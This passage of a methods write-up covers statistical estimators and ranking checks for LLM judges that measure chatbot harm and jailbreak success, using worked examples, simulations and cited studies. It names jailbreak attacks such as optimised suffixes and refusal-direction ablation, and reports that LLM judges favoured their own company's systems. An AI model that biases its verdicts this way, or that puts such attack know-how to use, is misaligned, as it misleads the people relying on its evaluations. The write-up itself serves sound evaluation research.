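ρ² = J² × θ(1 − θ) / (q(1 − q))

variance of PPI++ = (1 − ρ²) × variance of the human mean

For System A, ρ² is 0.27. Reducing false flags would raise it more than improving recall would. Cutting the false-flag rate f from 3% to 1% would make the judge worth about 285 extra human labels, while raising recall s from 0.80 to 0.90 would make it worth about 145.

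### The cost of estimating λ

A team has to estimate λ from its labels. The PPI++ paper says the method always improves on human labels alone, but *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is guaranteed only for large samples. With few labels, the error in λ can outweigh the help from the judge. For normally distributed labels, PPI++ improves on human labels alone only if the correlation between judge and human labels is above 1/√(m − 2), where m is the number of human labels. With 300 human labels the threshold is about 0.06, which looks easy to reach.

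λ is much harder to estimate well when labels are yes-or-no and harm is rare, because it then depends on a handful of harmful items. Mani and colleagues give an exact variance for a version that uses cross-fitting, in which a team splits its labels in half, estimates λ on each half, applies it to the other half and averages the two results. With System A's numbers, the formula gives a standard error of 0.76 points for 300 labels, so adding the judge improves precision as much as about 45 extra human labels would, not 110. With fewer than about 160 labels, cross-fitted PPI++ is less precise than human labels alone.

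Using all the labels both to estimate λ and to calculate the result wastes less. With the form described in the next section, it gives a standard error of about 0.71 for System A. However, the usual interval treats λ as known, so it is narrower than the human-only interval even when the true error is larger. On protein-structure data, where the predictions had a correlation of 0.81 with the truth, Mani and colleagues found that intervals of this kind from 20 labels contained the true value 87% of the time instead of the intended 95%. Cross-fitting avoids this overconfidence but gives up more than half of the gain on System A.

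### The efficient influence function estimator

Chen and colleagues compare these methods with one based on the efficient influence function, a tool from statistical theory for finding the most precise estimator possible under given assumptions. The estimator replaces each judge label with the estimated chance that a person would call the output harmful. In the example sample, people found 5 of the 18 flagged responses harmful and 2 of the 282 unflagged ones, so:

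estimate = 0.0454 × 5/18 + 0.9546 × 2/282 = 1.9%

For yes-or-no labels, this is PPI++ with λ estimated from the sample, which here gives 5/18 − 2/282, or 0.27. Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples it has the same variance as PPI++ with the best λ and as maximum likelihood, which picks the values of θ, s and f that make the observed labels most probable. Plain PPI has a larger variance, and Rogan–Gladen has a larger variance still.

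Their simulations drew 2,000 items at a time, with true rates from 10% to 90% and a judge whose sensitivity and specificity were each between 0.6 and 0.8. People labelled 20, 100 or 200 of the items, and each setting had 1,000 runs. PPI++ and the influence function estimator gave nearly identical 90% intervals, typically 35% to 55% narrower than those from plain PPI. When the judge was right only 60% of the time, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++ and the influence function estimator. The intervals from all the corrected methods contained the true rate about 90% of the time. The simulations don't cover harm rates below 10% or a judge with as few false flags as System A's.

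The same ordering appeared on real Chatbot Arena votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with three other models. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 were the judges, and human labels on a random tenth of each set were used for calibration. The 90% intervals had average widths of 0.27 to 0.30 for PPI++, the influence function estimator and maximum likelihood; 0.35 to 0.44 for plain PPI; and 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan–Gladen.

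Chen and colleagues do not include human labels alone in this comparison. A tenth of each set is only 41 to 49 votes, and the ordinary formula gives an interval 0.23 to 0.26 wide for that many. The judges therefore seem to have added nothing, which is unsurprising because their J was between 0.14 and 0.46 on the calibration votes.

The influence function estimator can make better use of a judge's scores than PPI++, because it can estimate the chance of harm separately at each score, while PPI++ has to fit a straight line. The gain depends on which responses the scores distinguish. Splitting System A's unflagged responses into borderline and low-scoring ones raises ρ² only from 0.27 to 0.28, because most of the remaining noise comes from the flagged responses, only a third of which are harmful. A score that separated harmful flagged responses from harmless ones would help far more.

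### Constrained maximum likelihood

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, start from maximum likelihood and restrict s and f to plausible ranges. These ranges are 75% credible intervals computed from the labelled sample. Each contains the true value with 75% probability, given the labels and a starting assumption that all values are equally likely. The ranges narrow as labels accumulate. Restricting s and f adds a little bias but reduces noise.

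By their theory, if a team knew s and f exactly, the standard error for System A with 300 labels would fall from 0.69 to about 0.26 points. But a one-point mistake in f would shift the estimate by about 1.1 points, and by the formula the advantage disappears once f is off by more than about 0.6 points. As with the Rogan–Gladen correction, mistakes in s matter far less.

The main experiments used two real datasets, one to estimate the share of unsafe answers from Alpaca-7B, with Llama 3.3 70B as the judge, and the other to estimate a small model's error rate at spotting toxic comments. Constrained maximum likelihood had a mean squared error up to about 9% lower than PPI++ and the influence function estimator, about the same improvement as 10% more labels would give. A stratified version, which sorts items by the judge's confidence and fits each group separately, cut mean squared error by up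 to about 23% on the toxic comments and more than 30% on the unsafe answers. The gains were largest with few labels. Both versions also did better than the alternatives on a third dataset, of hate speech and offensive language.

Most of the synthetic tests set the true rate between 40% and 60%. One test in the appendix covers rare failures, with 10,000 judge labels and 1,000 runs. The table gives its results for 100 human labels as typical errors (the square root of the mean squared error) and adds the error the human labels alone would give.

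| True rate | Judge | Constrained maximum likelihood | Human labels alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | s = 0.99, f = 0.01 | 1.3 points | 5.0 points |
| 2% | s = 0.99, f = 0.01 | 1.2 points | 1.4 points |
| 1% | s = 0.99, f = 0.01 | 7.7 points | 1.0 point |
| 50% | s = 0.70, f = 0.30 | 4.8 points | 5.0 points |
| 2% | s = 0.70, f = 0.30 | 4.8 points | 1.4 points |
| 1% | s = 0.70, f = 0.30 | 7.2 points | 1.0 point |

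At a 1% failure rate, the method is more than seven times worse than ignoring the judge, even when the judge is excellent. Shen and colleagues note that the model is hard to estimate when the sample contains few failures. At this rate, about 37% of 100-item samples contain none. The average estimate in the third row is only 1.8%, so a few very inaccurate runs probably account for most of the error. The method suits small samples in which harm is common, as when measuring attack success rates in red teaming.

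### Samples that are not random

If some outputs were more likely to be labelled than others, the formula needs the sampling weights. With y_i, g_i and π_i for the human label, the judge's flag and the chance of selection, as before, and n for the number of outputs the judge scored:

estimate = λq + (1/n) × Σ (y_i − λg_i) / π_i

The sum runs over the labelled outputs. Suppose the team labels 78 flagged responses and 222 unflagged ones, and finds about 28 harmful. The human mean is then 9.5%, while the judge flagged 26% of the sample. Without weights, plain PPI gives 9.5 + 4.5 − 26, or −12%. The influence function estimator still gives 2% without weights, because the team selected responses only by the judge's verdict and the estimator calculates the harmful share separately for each verdict. If the team selects by score, topic or anything else, it must use the weights.

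This design is also much more precise, with a standard error of 0.48 points that would take about 850 random labels to match. Using the judge to adjust a random sample improves precision as much as adding about 110 human labels. Also using it to decide which responses people read raises that to about 550. Dividing responses by verdict barely helped with estimating recall, where the difficulty is the harmful responses the judge missed. It helps with θ because much of the uncertainty lies in the 454 flagged responses, and a random sample of 300 contains only about 14 of them.

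Most work on PPI assumes that the sampling rule is fixed before anyone sees a label. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), recent extensions also cover designs that use earlier labels to choose the next items.

### Intervals when the sample holds few harmful items

The normal interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works badly with six harmful items. A sample of 300 with only two harmful items gives 0.7% plus or minus 0.9 percentage points, which is entirely below the true 2%. About 6% of samples of this size from System A contain two or fewer harmful items, but the interval should fall below the true rate only 2.5% of the time. If a sample has no harmful items, PPI++ sets λ to zero and gives a harm rate of 0% with a standard error of zero. Chen and colleagues calculate their intervals on the log-odds scale, which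 keeps the limits between 0 and 1 but cannot handle an estimate of exactly zero.

The bootstrap also fails when the sample has no harmful items, and the evidence on it is mixed. *Confidence intervals for class prevalences under prior probability shift* (2019) reports that with small samples and a rare class, normal intervals around maximum-likelihood estimates became unstable, while bootstrap intervals did well. In Arawjo's simulations, bootstrap intervals were almost always too narrow with fewer than 100 items, and the paper recommends Wilson's interval for a single yes-or-no rate. *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Intervals for Naive Rare-Event Estimators* (2023) reports that for rare events even Wilson's interval can contain the true rate less often than it should. The exact interval, which uses the binomial distribution directly, always contains the true rate at least as often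 as it should, but it is wider.

The table shows each method's result when people find 6 harmful responses in 300. The last row uses Wilson's formula with a sample size of 390, because 390 random labels would give the same standard error (0.71 points) as the PPI++ estimate of 2%.

| Method | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| Normal, human labels alone | 0.4% to 3.6% |
| Wilson, human labels alone | 0.9% to 4.3% |
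| Exact, human labels alone | 0.7% to 4.3% |
| Wilson, PPI++ | 1.0% to 3.9% |

For a published safety claim, the exact interval from the human labels is the safer choice, and it costs little here.

Perfect agreement in a small sample can also mislead. System A's judge would match the human labels on every item in about 36% of samples of 30. Plain PPI would then give the judge's raw rate of 4.54% with almost no uncertainty. Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary items to the labelled set, one false flag and one miss, and disclosing them.

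### Choosing between the methods

The choice depends first on where the human labels come from. If they come from another system or an earlier period, the judge's mean on them no longer estimates its mean on the current outputs. Fiedler shows that PPI++ is then unbiased only with λ = 1/J, which turns it into the Rogan–Gladen estimator. For System A, λ would be 1.3 instead of 0.35. The estimate also becomes sensitive to a weak judge, because 1/J grows without limit as J approaches zero, while the λ that minimises noise shrinks to zero.

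When the labels come from the same outputs, the choice is between PPI++ and human labels alone, and it depends mostly on ρ². Arawjo's simulations suggest that a judge is worth using when ρ² is at least 0.4 and not when it is below 0.2. The next table shows how many random human labels alone would match 100 human labels combined with a judge whose s is 0.80, assuming that the team knows the best λ. A ρ² of 0.4 corresponds to 167 labels, and a ρ² of 0.2 to 125.

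| True harm rate (θ) | f = 3% (J = 0.77) | f = 1% (J = 0.79) | f = 0.1% (J = 0.80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 257 | 284 | 298 |
| 10% | 226 | 325 | 440 |
| 2% | 137 | 195 | 399 |
| 0.2% | 104 | 112 | 197 |

J is almost the same in all three columns, so it can't settle the choice without θ and f. A rough θ from a pilot sample is enough to find the right row. A team can then choose as follows:

1. **The labels come from elsewhere.** Use Rogan–Gladen, but only if there is evidence that s and f carry over, J is well above zero and the team has measured f to within a small fraction of θ. Otherwise, label a new sample.
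2. **The labels are a random sample of the same outputs.** Use PPI++ if ρ² is at least 0.4, and human labels alone if it is below 0.2. In between, PPI++ needs a few hundred labels to be worth the trouble when harm is as rare as in System A.
3. **The sample contains fewer than about ten harmful items.** Report the exact interval from the human labels, whatever the judge's ρ².
4. **Nobody has labelled anything yet.** Sample flagged and unflagged outputs separately and weight the results. For the judge with f = 3%, 100 labels divided in the best way match about 280 random ones, both at θ = 2% and at θ = 0.2%. At the lower rate the sample will usually contain no misses, so the team should use the rule of three to put an upper limit on the harm among unflagged outputs.

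The budget matters most for a team that measures harm repeatedly. Rogan–Gladen needs about 2,900 calibration labels to reach a standard error of half a point for System A, and the team can reuse them every week. PPI++ with 300 new labels a week uses about as many in ten weeks, and its standard error in any one week is larger, about 0.7 points. But its errors are independent from week to week, so the ten-week average has a standard error of about 0.2 points. An error in f repeats in every Rogan–Gladen estimate, so averaging doesn't remove it. New labels also keep the estimate centred on the truth if a system update changes the judge's error rates, which old calibration labels would not reveal.

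## Why item-level agreement does not settle the ranking of systems

A judge that makes the same error on every chatbot can get the harm rates badly wrong and still rank the chatbots correctly. If it wrongly flags 3% of harmless responses from each chatbot, every flagged rate is too high by nearly the same amount and the order stays the same. A team that wants only a ranking can therefore get a correct one from a judge that agrees poorly with people. Even a judge that almost always agrees with people can get the ranking wrong.

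### A weak judge that ranks correctly

The flagged rate is q = f + θJ. If two systems have the same s and f, the difference between their flagged rates is the true gap multiplied by J. Flagged rates therefore put any number of such systems in the right order if J is positive and in reverse order if J is negative. If J is zero, every system has the same flagged rate.

Suppose a second chatbot, System B, also gives 10,000 responses, of which 300 are harmful, so its θ is 3% against System A's 2%. A judge with s = 0.30 and f = 0.01 on both systems misses seven in ten harmful responses and wrongly flags one in a hundred harmless ones. Its kappa is only 0.32 on A and 0.35 on B. It still ranks the systems correctly, flagging 1.58% of A's responses and 1.87% of B's. But it understates the difference between them, since B's harm rate is 50% higher than A's and its flagged rate is only 18% higher.

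A judge with a low J needs a larger sample to rank systems reliably. With 10,000 responses per system, this judge would put A and B in the right order about 94% of the time. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, it would need about 32,000 responses per system. A judge with s = 0.80 and f = 0.03 on both systems would need about 12,000, and a perfect judge about 3,800. Judge labels are often cheap enough to collect 32,000 per system.

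Real judges can show the same pattern. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026) had five language models choose the better of two responses in 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons that people had already voted on. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had kappas of 0.27 and 0.30 with the voters, yet each model's ranking of the nine systems had a Kendall's tau of 0.89 with the voters' ranking. Kendall's tau is the share of system pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, so two of the 36 pairs were reversed. The other three judges' rankings agreed less with the voters' ranking, and the next section covers such failures.

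### A strong judge that ranks wrongly

System A's usual judge has s = 0.80 and f = 0.03, and most of its false flags fall on answers that refuse or discuss something dangerous. Suppose that System B refuses in one bland sentence, which the judge flags no more often than an everyday answer. Its false positive rate on B is then 1%, and its flagged rate is:

q_B = 0.03 × 0.80 + 0.97 × 0.01 = 0.024 + 0.0097 = 0.0337

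The judge flags 3.37% of B's responses and 4.54% of A's, so B looks safer even though it is the more harmful system. Yet the judge is right on 98.4% of B's responses and 96.7% of A's, and its kappa is higher than the weak judge's on both systems.

| Judge | Flagged rate, A (θ = 2%) | Flagged rate, B (θ = 3%) | Kappa, A | Kappa, B | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 0.30 and f = 0.01 on both | 1.58% | 1.87% | 0.32 | 0.35 | Correct |
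| s = 0.80 on both, f = 0.03 on A and 0.01 on B | 4.54% | 3.37% | 0.47 | 0.75 | Reversed |

More data would not help, because with 10,000 responses per system the 95% interval for the difference is already 0.6 to 1.7 points in the wrong direction.

The general formula shows how much each kind of error contributes. Let J̄ and θ̄ be the averages of the two systems' values. Then:

q_B − q_A = J̄(θ_B − θ_A) + θ̄(s_B − s_A) + (1 − θ̄)(f_B − f_A)

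Only J̄(θ_B − θ_A) reflects a real difference in harm. The rest comes from the judge treating the two systems differently. For A and B, the real difference contributes 0.78 points, the difference in s contributes nothing and the difference in f contributes −1.95 points, for a total of −1.17.

When harm is rare, θ̄ is small and 1 − θ̄ is close to 1, so differences in f affect the comparison far more than differences in s. At an average harm rate of 2.5%, a one-point difference in f shifts the comparison 39 times as much as a one-point difference in s. At 50%, they have equal effect. With s at 0.80 on both systems and f at 3% on A, the order flips once f on B drops below about 2.2%. With f equal on both, s on B would have to fall from 0.80 to 0.54 to flip the order.

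The next table repeats this calculation for other pairs of systems. In each pair, one system is 50% more harmful than the other, and the judge starts with s = 0.80 and f = 3% on both systems.

| True harm rates | The order flips if f on the more harmful system falls below | Or if s on it falls below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% and 0.3% | 2.9% | 0.54 |
| 2% and 3% | 2.2% | 0.54 |
| 5% and 7.5% | 0.9% | 0.54 |
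| 20% and 30% | Never | 0.54 |

At rates like those in the first row, a change in f of less than a tenth of a point decides which system looks safer. In a red-teaming test where a fifth of responses are harmful, the order would stay the same even if the judge stopped making false flags on the worse system. Differences in f can therefore easily change the ranking of well-behaved systems on ordinary traffic, but are unlikely to change rankings from attacks that often succeed.

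A judge whose error rates differ between systems can also exaggerate a true gap. If f were 1% on A and 3% on B, the judge would flag 2.6% of A's responses and 5.3% of B's, so B would look about twice as harmful as A.

### Equal accuracy does not protect the order

Checking that a judge is equally accurate on every system does not ensure that it ranks them correctly. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each give harmful answers half the time, and the judge is right on 80% of the responses from each. The measured attack success rates are nevertheless 46% for one and 60% for the other.

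Those figures imply s = 0.76 and f = 0.16 on the system that looks safer, and s = 0.90 and f = 0.30 on the other. The judge makes the same number of mistakes on both systems, but they are mostly misses on the first and mostly false flags on the second. J and kappa are both 0.60 on each system. Reporting accuracy, balanced accuracy and kappa for each system would therefore not show the problem, but reporting s and f would. The bias is large enough that the system that looks safer would have to be harmful 73% of the time for its measured rate to match the other's.

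Accuracy alone guarantees the correct order of two systems only if it is extremely high. Each mistake changes the number of flagged responses by one, so a judge that mislabels a share e of a system's responses gives a flagged rate within e of the true rate. If the true rates are one percentage point apart, as for A and B, the judge must be right on more than 99.5% of each system's responses to rule out a reversal.

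Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each system and each attack method. That is the right check, but it can take a lot of human labeling. To have an 80% chance of detecting that f is 2.2% on B rather than 3%, people would have to label about 6,300 harmless responses from each system. Comparing A and B by hand would take about 3,800 responses from each.

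A less laborious way to get the ranking right is to have people read only the 791 flagged responses, 454 from System A and 337 from System B. If the readers make no mistakes, they remove every false flag and confirm 160 and 240 responses as harmful, which restores the right order with a gap of four standard errors. This means f no longer matters, and B would look safer than A only if s on B were below 0.53. Since s could still differ between the systems, the team should also look for missed harm in each system's unflagged responses.

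### Why a judge's errors differ between systems

A judge can misrank systems because of how one system words its safe answers. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreaking study in which both a rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge often counted Claude 2.1's distinctive safe responses as harmful. The judges rarely made this mistake on other models, so it mainly raised Claude 2.1's measured attack success rate. In the data from Wan and colleagues, OpenAI's moderation tool made a similar mistake on one Llama model's refusals.

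Response length can also distort the ranking. *HarmBench* reports that attack success rates fall as the tested model writes more, and it fixes the number of tokens each model generates to control for this. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that the drop comes from the judge's errors instead. Adding text to a harmful answer should not make it harmless unless the new text takes back what came before, but it can easily change the judge's verdict. Experiments by Eiras and colleagues support this explanation, since a classifier missed a harmful passage when harmless text followed it. A system that adds long caveats to its answers may therefore look safer than an equally harmful system that answers briefly.

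A judge's errors can depend on the attack as well as the system. Some attacks add strings of nonsense characters to a request, which may make a model hallucinate an answer that looks like compliance but contains nothing usable. Judges often count such answers as successes, which favours the attacks that produce them. In one study, the judge flagged responses that contained only an end-of-text or unknown-word marker, until the researchers filtered them out.

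Large enough differences in s can alone reverse the order of two systems. In the same data, the HarmBench classifier had a lower s on Llama 3 than on Llama 2, so it flagged fewer of Llama 3's responses, even though the human annotator had found slightly more of Llama 3's responses harmful.

A judge may also favour systems from its own company. Han and Kim took comparisons in which exactly one of the two systems came from a given provider, and measured how often each judge and the human voters chose that provider's system. The judges did not see system names. The table gives the difference in win rate between each judge and the human voters, in percentage points.

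| Judge | Company | Own company's systems, judge minus voters | Own company minus average of the others (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | +10.1 | +17.3 (14.1 to 21.1) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | +7.2 | +12.9 (9.8 to 16.3) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | −10.4 | −13.6 (−16.7 to −10.5) |
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | −7.4 | −3.9 (−8.2 to 0.3) |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Google | +15.5 | +19.3 (16.1 to 22.4) |

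Three of the five judges favoured their own company's systems, but Haiku disfavoured its own company's, and Luna favoured Anthropic's by 24.5 points. All five rated systems from Mistral and Alibaba lower than the voters did. These leanings are large enough to change rankings. The voters put Claude Opus 4 seventh of nine, while the Opus and Sonnet judges put it fourth. A judge from a company with no system in the comparison would avoid one source of bias, but Luna's preference for Anthropic shows that such a judge would not necessarily be neutral.

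Han and Kim compare the judges with Arena voters, whose preferences do not measure correctness, so some of these leanings may be good judgment. The judges were also asked to choose the better answer rather than to detect harm. A harm judge with a similar leaning would probably be more lenient with all of the favoured company's responses, which would lower both s and f on them.

### The same question about search engines

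Researchers who evaluate search engines have studied label agreement and ranking agreement separately for decades. Human assessors label which documents are relevant to each query, and researchers score each engine by how highly it places those documents. Assessors often disagree, so researchers needed to find out whether using a different assessor would change the ranking of the engines.

*Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (Voorhees, 2000) tested whether the choice of assessor changes the ranking of search engines. It used data from TREC, a series of search evaluations organised by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Three assessors independently labelled documents for each of 48 queries, and Voorhees ranked the engines using different combinations of their labels. NIST gives the mean Kendall's tau between the rankings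 as 0.938, which means that about 3% of pairs of engines changed order. The engines' absolute scores, however, changed with the assessor. Voorhees's slides, *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, report similar results with other queries, measures and groups of assessors.

The assessors whose labels produced these stable rankings agreed rather poorly with one another. *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth* (2012) reanalyses the same data. By its estimates, one alternative assessor accepted about 51% of the documents the original assessor had called relevant, and 5% of the rest. If we treat the original labels as the truth, this assessor is a judge with s = 0.51, f = 0.05 and a kappa of about 0.44.

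Language models now do some of this labelling. *Judging the Judges* (Rahmani, Siro and colleagues, 2025) compared 42 sets of machine-made relevance labels from eight teams, each covering the same 4,423 query-passage pairs. Kappa with the human labels ran from 0.06 to 0.29 on a four-grade scale, but Kendall's tau for the system rankings ran from 0.83 to 0.95. Four of the sets show that kappa and tau are only loosely connected.

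| Label set | Kappa | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with a standard prompt (highest kappa) | 0.29 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3 8B trained on older human labels (highest tau) | 0.18 | 0.95 |
| Llama 3 8B trained by another team on similar labels | 0.26 | 0.84 |
| A method that looks for key facts in each passage (lowest kappa) | 0.06 | 0.87 |

Across all 42 sets, kappa and tau correlate at only about 0.17, so choosing the labels with the best item agreement would have been little better for ranking search engines than choosing at random.

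Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods*, found the same mismatch when comparing labelling methods. They had GPT-4o either grade each passage from 0 to 3 or say which of two passages was more relevant. When people had given one passage the top grade for a query and another the bottom grade, the pairwise method agreed with their order 91% of the time, against 79% for grading. But grading ranked search engines more like the human labels did on all three test collections, with a tau of 0.89 to 0.92, against 0.82 to 0.91 for the pairwise method. The human ranking also came from grades, which may have given grading an advantage.

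A high tau can also come from an easy comparison. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) points out that adding more systems of widely varying quality raises the correlation even if the judge cannot tell the best ones apart. In the formula above, the real difference in harm between a very safe chatbot and a very unsafe one would outweigh almost any difference in f, but the difference between two leading chatbots might not.

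The findings from search evaluation also depend on errors falling evenly across systems. Carterette and Soboroff (2010), in *The Effect of Assessor Errors on IR System Evaluation*, found that systematic mistakes by some assessors could have a large effect on system rankings. According to *Assessor disagreement and document retrieval depth*, "liberal" assessors disrupted the rankings in their simulations, while "conservative" ones left them stable. Because most documents are irrelevant, an assessor who accepts too many makes many more mistakes than one who accepts too few. Similarly, false flags outnumber misses when harm is rare.

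Uneven errors may affect the rankings of newer search engines more than those of older ones. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) had new assessors relabel a test collection from 2019. The overall ranking barely changed (tau of about 0.9), but engines built on large language models, or trained to copy them, changed rank more than the others and often dropped. Parry and colleagues suspect that developers have fitted such engines to the original assessors' opinions.

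Rankings are less protected from judging errors in harm evaluation than in any of these search tests. Search engines choose from a shared collection of documents, so if an assessor wrongly calls a document relevant, every engine that returned it benefits. Chatbots write their own responses, so if a judge wrongly favors a particular style of refusal, only one chatbot may benefit. The evidence from search therefore supports the view that rankings can be good despite poor agreement, but it can't show that a harm judge's errors are spread evenly enough across chatbots for this to happen.

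## Comparing the judge's ranking with the human ranking

A team that wants to publish a ranking has to test the judge against human labels on responses from every chatbot being ranked. A pooled sample would give only an average s and f, which would hide the differences between chatbots that can reverse their order.

### The procedure

1. Send the same requests to every system and have the judge label all the responses.
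2. Draw an audit sample from each system by the same random procedure. People label it without seeing the judge's verdicts or the systems' names.
3. Estimate s and f for each system, with intervals.
4. Rank the systems by the harm rates that the human labels give, then rank them again by the judge's flagged rates.
5. Compare the two orders with Kendall's tau, and list the pairs of systems that change places.
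6. Put an interval on the gap between each pair by resampling requests.

Step 6 uses the bootstrap described earlier, but draws requests instead of single responses. It keeps all responses to each drawn request together, including multiple responses from the same system. The share of resamples in which two systems change places shows how fragile their order is.

Resampling the same requests for all systems usually gives narrower intervals, because some requests are more likely to draw harmful responses from every system. Suppose System A and System B (true harm rates of 2% and 3%) answered the same 10,000 requests, and 100 requests drew a harmful response from both. The standard error of the gap between their true rates is then 0.17 percentage points, compared with 0.22 if the calculation ignores the pairing.

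The human ranking is also an estimate. With 300 random labels per system, the human labels would tie A and B or put them in the wrong order about a quarter of the time. Before attributing a reversed pair to judge error, the team should check that the human labels can order that pair reliably.

### What Kendall's tau can show

Kendall's tau, defined in the previous section, determines the share of system pairs that the judge and the humans rank in opposite orders. For n systems there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, and the share reversed is (1 − τ)/2. A tau of 0.9 means that 5% of pairs are reversed, and a tau of 0.5 means that 25% are.

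A sensible baseline is how well a ranking based on a different person's labels agrees with the human ranking. *How to Evaluate your Question Answering System Every Day* reports this agreement for 41 question-answering systems. Rankings based on one human judge had an average tau of 0.956 with the official ranking, which used three judges per question. An automatic scorer reached 0.920. Of the 820 pairs of systems, about 18 were reversed with a single human judge and about 33 with the automatic scorer.

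*NormasTCU* (2026) describes a convention from Voorhees that researchers often follow. It treats two rankings as equivalent for practical purposes if their tau is at least 0.9, and as noticeably different if it is below 0.8. The convention works poorly when only a few chatbots are ranked. The last column of the table gives the standard deviation of tau between two unrelated rankings, which shows how easily chance can produce a fairly high tau.

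| Systems | Pairs | Tau after one reversal | Standard deviation of tau by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| 9 | 36 | 0.94 | 0.27 |
| 41 | 820 | 0.998 | 0.11 |

*EmbodiSafety* (2026), a benchmark of how AI models for robots and other physical systems handle risk, shows how much small score changes can move tau when there are only five systems. It rescored the same answers with two other judges. On one of the two tracks, the original GPT-5 judge gave three of the models 50.3%, 51.5% and 52.2%. Gemini 3.7 Flash moved the best of these three to last among them, which reversed two of the ten pairs and gave a tau of 0.6, though no model's score changed by more than 1.5 points. The three models are best read as tied, which is clear from the list of reversed pairs but not from tau alone.

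Adding weak systems to a comparison raises tau, as the previous section noted. Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, measured the effect on 75 search systems that both people and a language model had scored. Tau was 0.89 across all 75 but 0.51 among the top 20, where the model reversed the human order of about a quarter of the pairs. Some of those reversals may be noise, because people had labelled only 27 queries. A buyer choosing among the leading systems should look at the reversals among them.

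### Eight judges on the same responses

Wan and colleagues ran the clearest test on harm, using eight judges on the same responses from Llama 2 and Llama 3 chat models. The earlier table of their results pooled the two models. This table separates them and covers only the attack whose responses a person had labelled, with 520 responses per model.

| Judge | Kappa with human labels | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Which looks more harmful |
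|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | – | 4.2% | 5.0% | Llama 3 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 0.81 | 4.4% | 4.6% | Llama 3 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.79 | 6.7% | 5.8% | Llama 2 |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 0.76 | 4.4% | 5.2% | Llama 3 |
| GPT-4o, 0–10 rating, with criteria | 0.71 | 6.3% | 6.2% | Llama 2 |
| Refusal matching | 0.69 | 6.7% | 6.3% | Llama 2 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.65 | 4.4% | 1.9% | Llama 2 |
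| GPT-4o, 1–5 rating, no criteria | 0.65 | 4.6% | 4.6% | Tie |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.21 | 3.5% | 7.7% | Llama 3 |

The human labels do not establish which model is more harmful. One model has 22 responses labeled harmful and the other has 26, and the 95% interval for the gap in harm rates runs from about −1.8 to +3.3 points. If both models had the same harm rate, the probability of a gap at least this large would be 0.66 (Fisher's exact test). A fair summary of the human labels is a tie, and six of the eight judges also put the models within a point of each other. It therefore means little that four judges reverse the human order, including the one with the second-highest kappa, or that the judge with by far the lowest kappa matches it.

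The two models' scores differed under the other two judges. For the HarmBench classifier, the p-value was 0.03, but the difference was no longer significant after Wan and colleagues applied Holm's correction, which raises p-values to allow for several tests at once. For OpenAI Moderation, the p-value was 0.03 even after the correction. A study that used only OpenAI Moderation could therefore have published a statistically significant finding that Llama 3 is the more vulnerable model, while one that used only the HarmBench classifier would have leaned towards the opposite ranking.

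The counts show where the two false gaps come from:

- **OpenAI Moderation** flagged 40 responses from Llama 3 and 18 from Llama 2. It wrongly flagged 34 and 11 of these, so false flags account for the whole gap. Nearly all of the 34 were the refusals described earlier.
- **The HarmBench classifier** flagged 10 responses from Llama 3 and 23 from Llama 2. It caught seven fewer harmful responses from Llama 3 and made six fewer false flags. Most of its misses on Llama 3 were the misinformation answers described earlier.

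Only one person, the first author, labelled these responses, and changing five of the 1,040 labels could reverse the human order. Misinformation is also hard to label, and the HarmBench classifier disagreed with the annotator on 14 misinformation responses from Llama 3. If the classifier was right about all of them, Llama 3's harm rate would be 2.3%, and Llama 2 would be the more harmful model. A second annotator could settle this by relabelling only the 112 responses on which the eight judges disagreed.

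### Ranking attack methods

Wan and colleagues also compared two attacks. The first appends a machine-optimised string to the request, and the second, refusal-direction ablation, alters the model's internal activity so that it stops refusing. Both attacks used the same requests, so the researchers applied McNemar's test, which counts only the requests on which the two attacks had different outcomes. All eight judges ranked ablation ahead on both models, by 58 to 91 points, with corrected p-values below 0.001.

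Nobody labelled the ablation responses, so s and f on them are unknown, but the ranking is unlikely to be wrong. The lowest flagged rate under ablation was about 66%. Even if only 22% of those flags were correct, which is as low as the precision *A Coin Flip for Safety* found for one judge, the true rate would be at least 14%, about three times the human rate under the first attack.

Judges do much worse when the attacks are closer together. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, had five people rate 1,361 responses to 17 attack methods and took the median rating for each response. They then ranked the methods by the human ratings and by each judge's ratings. The table uses Spearman's correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 like tau but is based on how far apart each method's positions are in the two rankings.

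| Judge | Average error per response (0–1 scale) | Spearman correlation of rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal matching | 0.58 | −0.39 |
| PAIR prompt | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.09 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT, trained classifier | 0.08 | 0.90 |
| StrongREJECT, prompted with a rubric | 0.08 | 0.85 |

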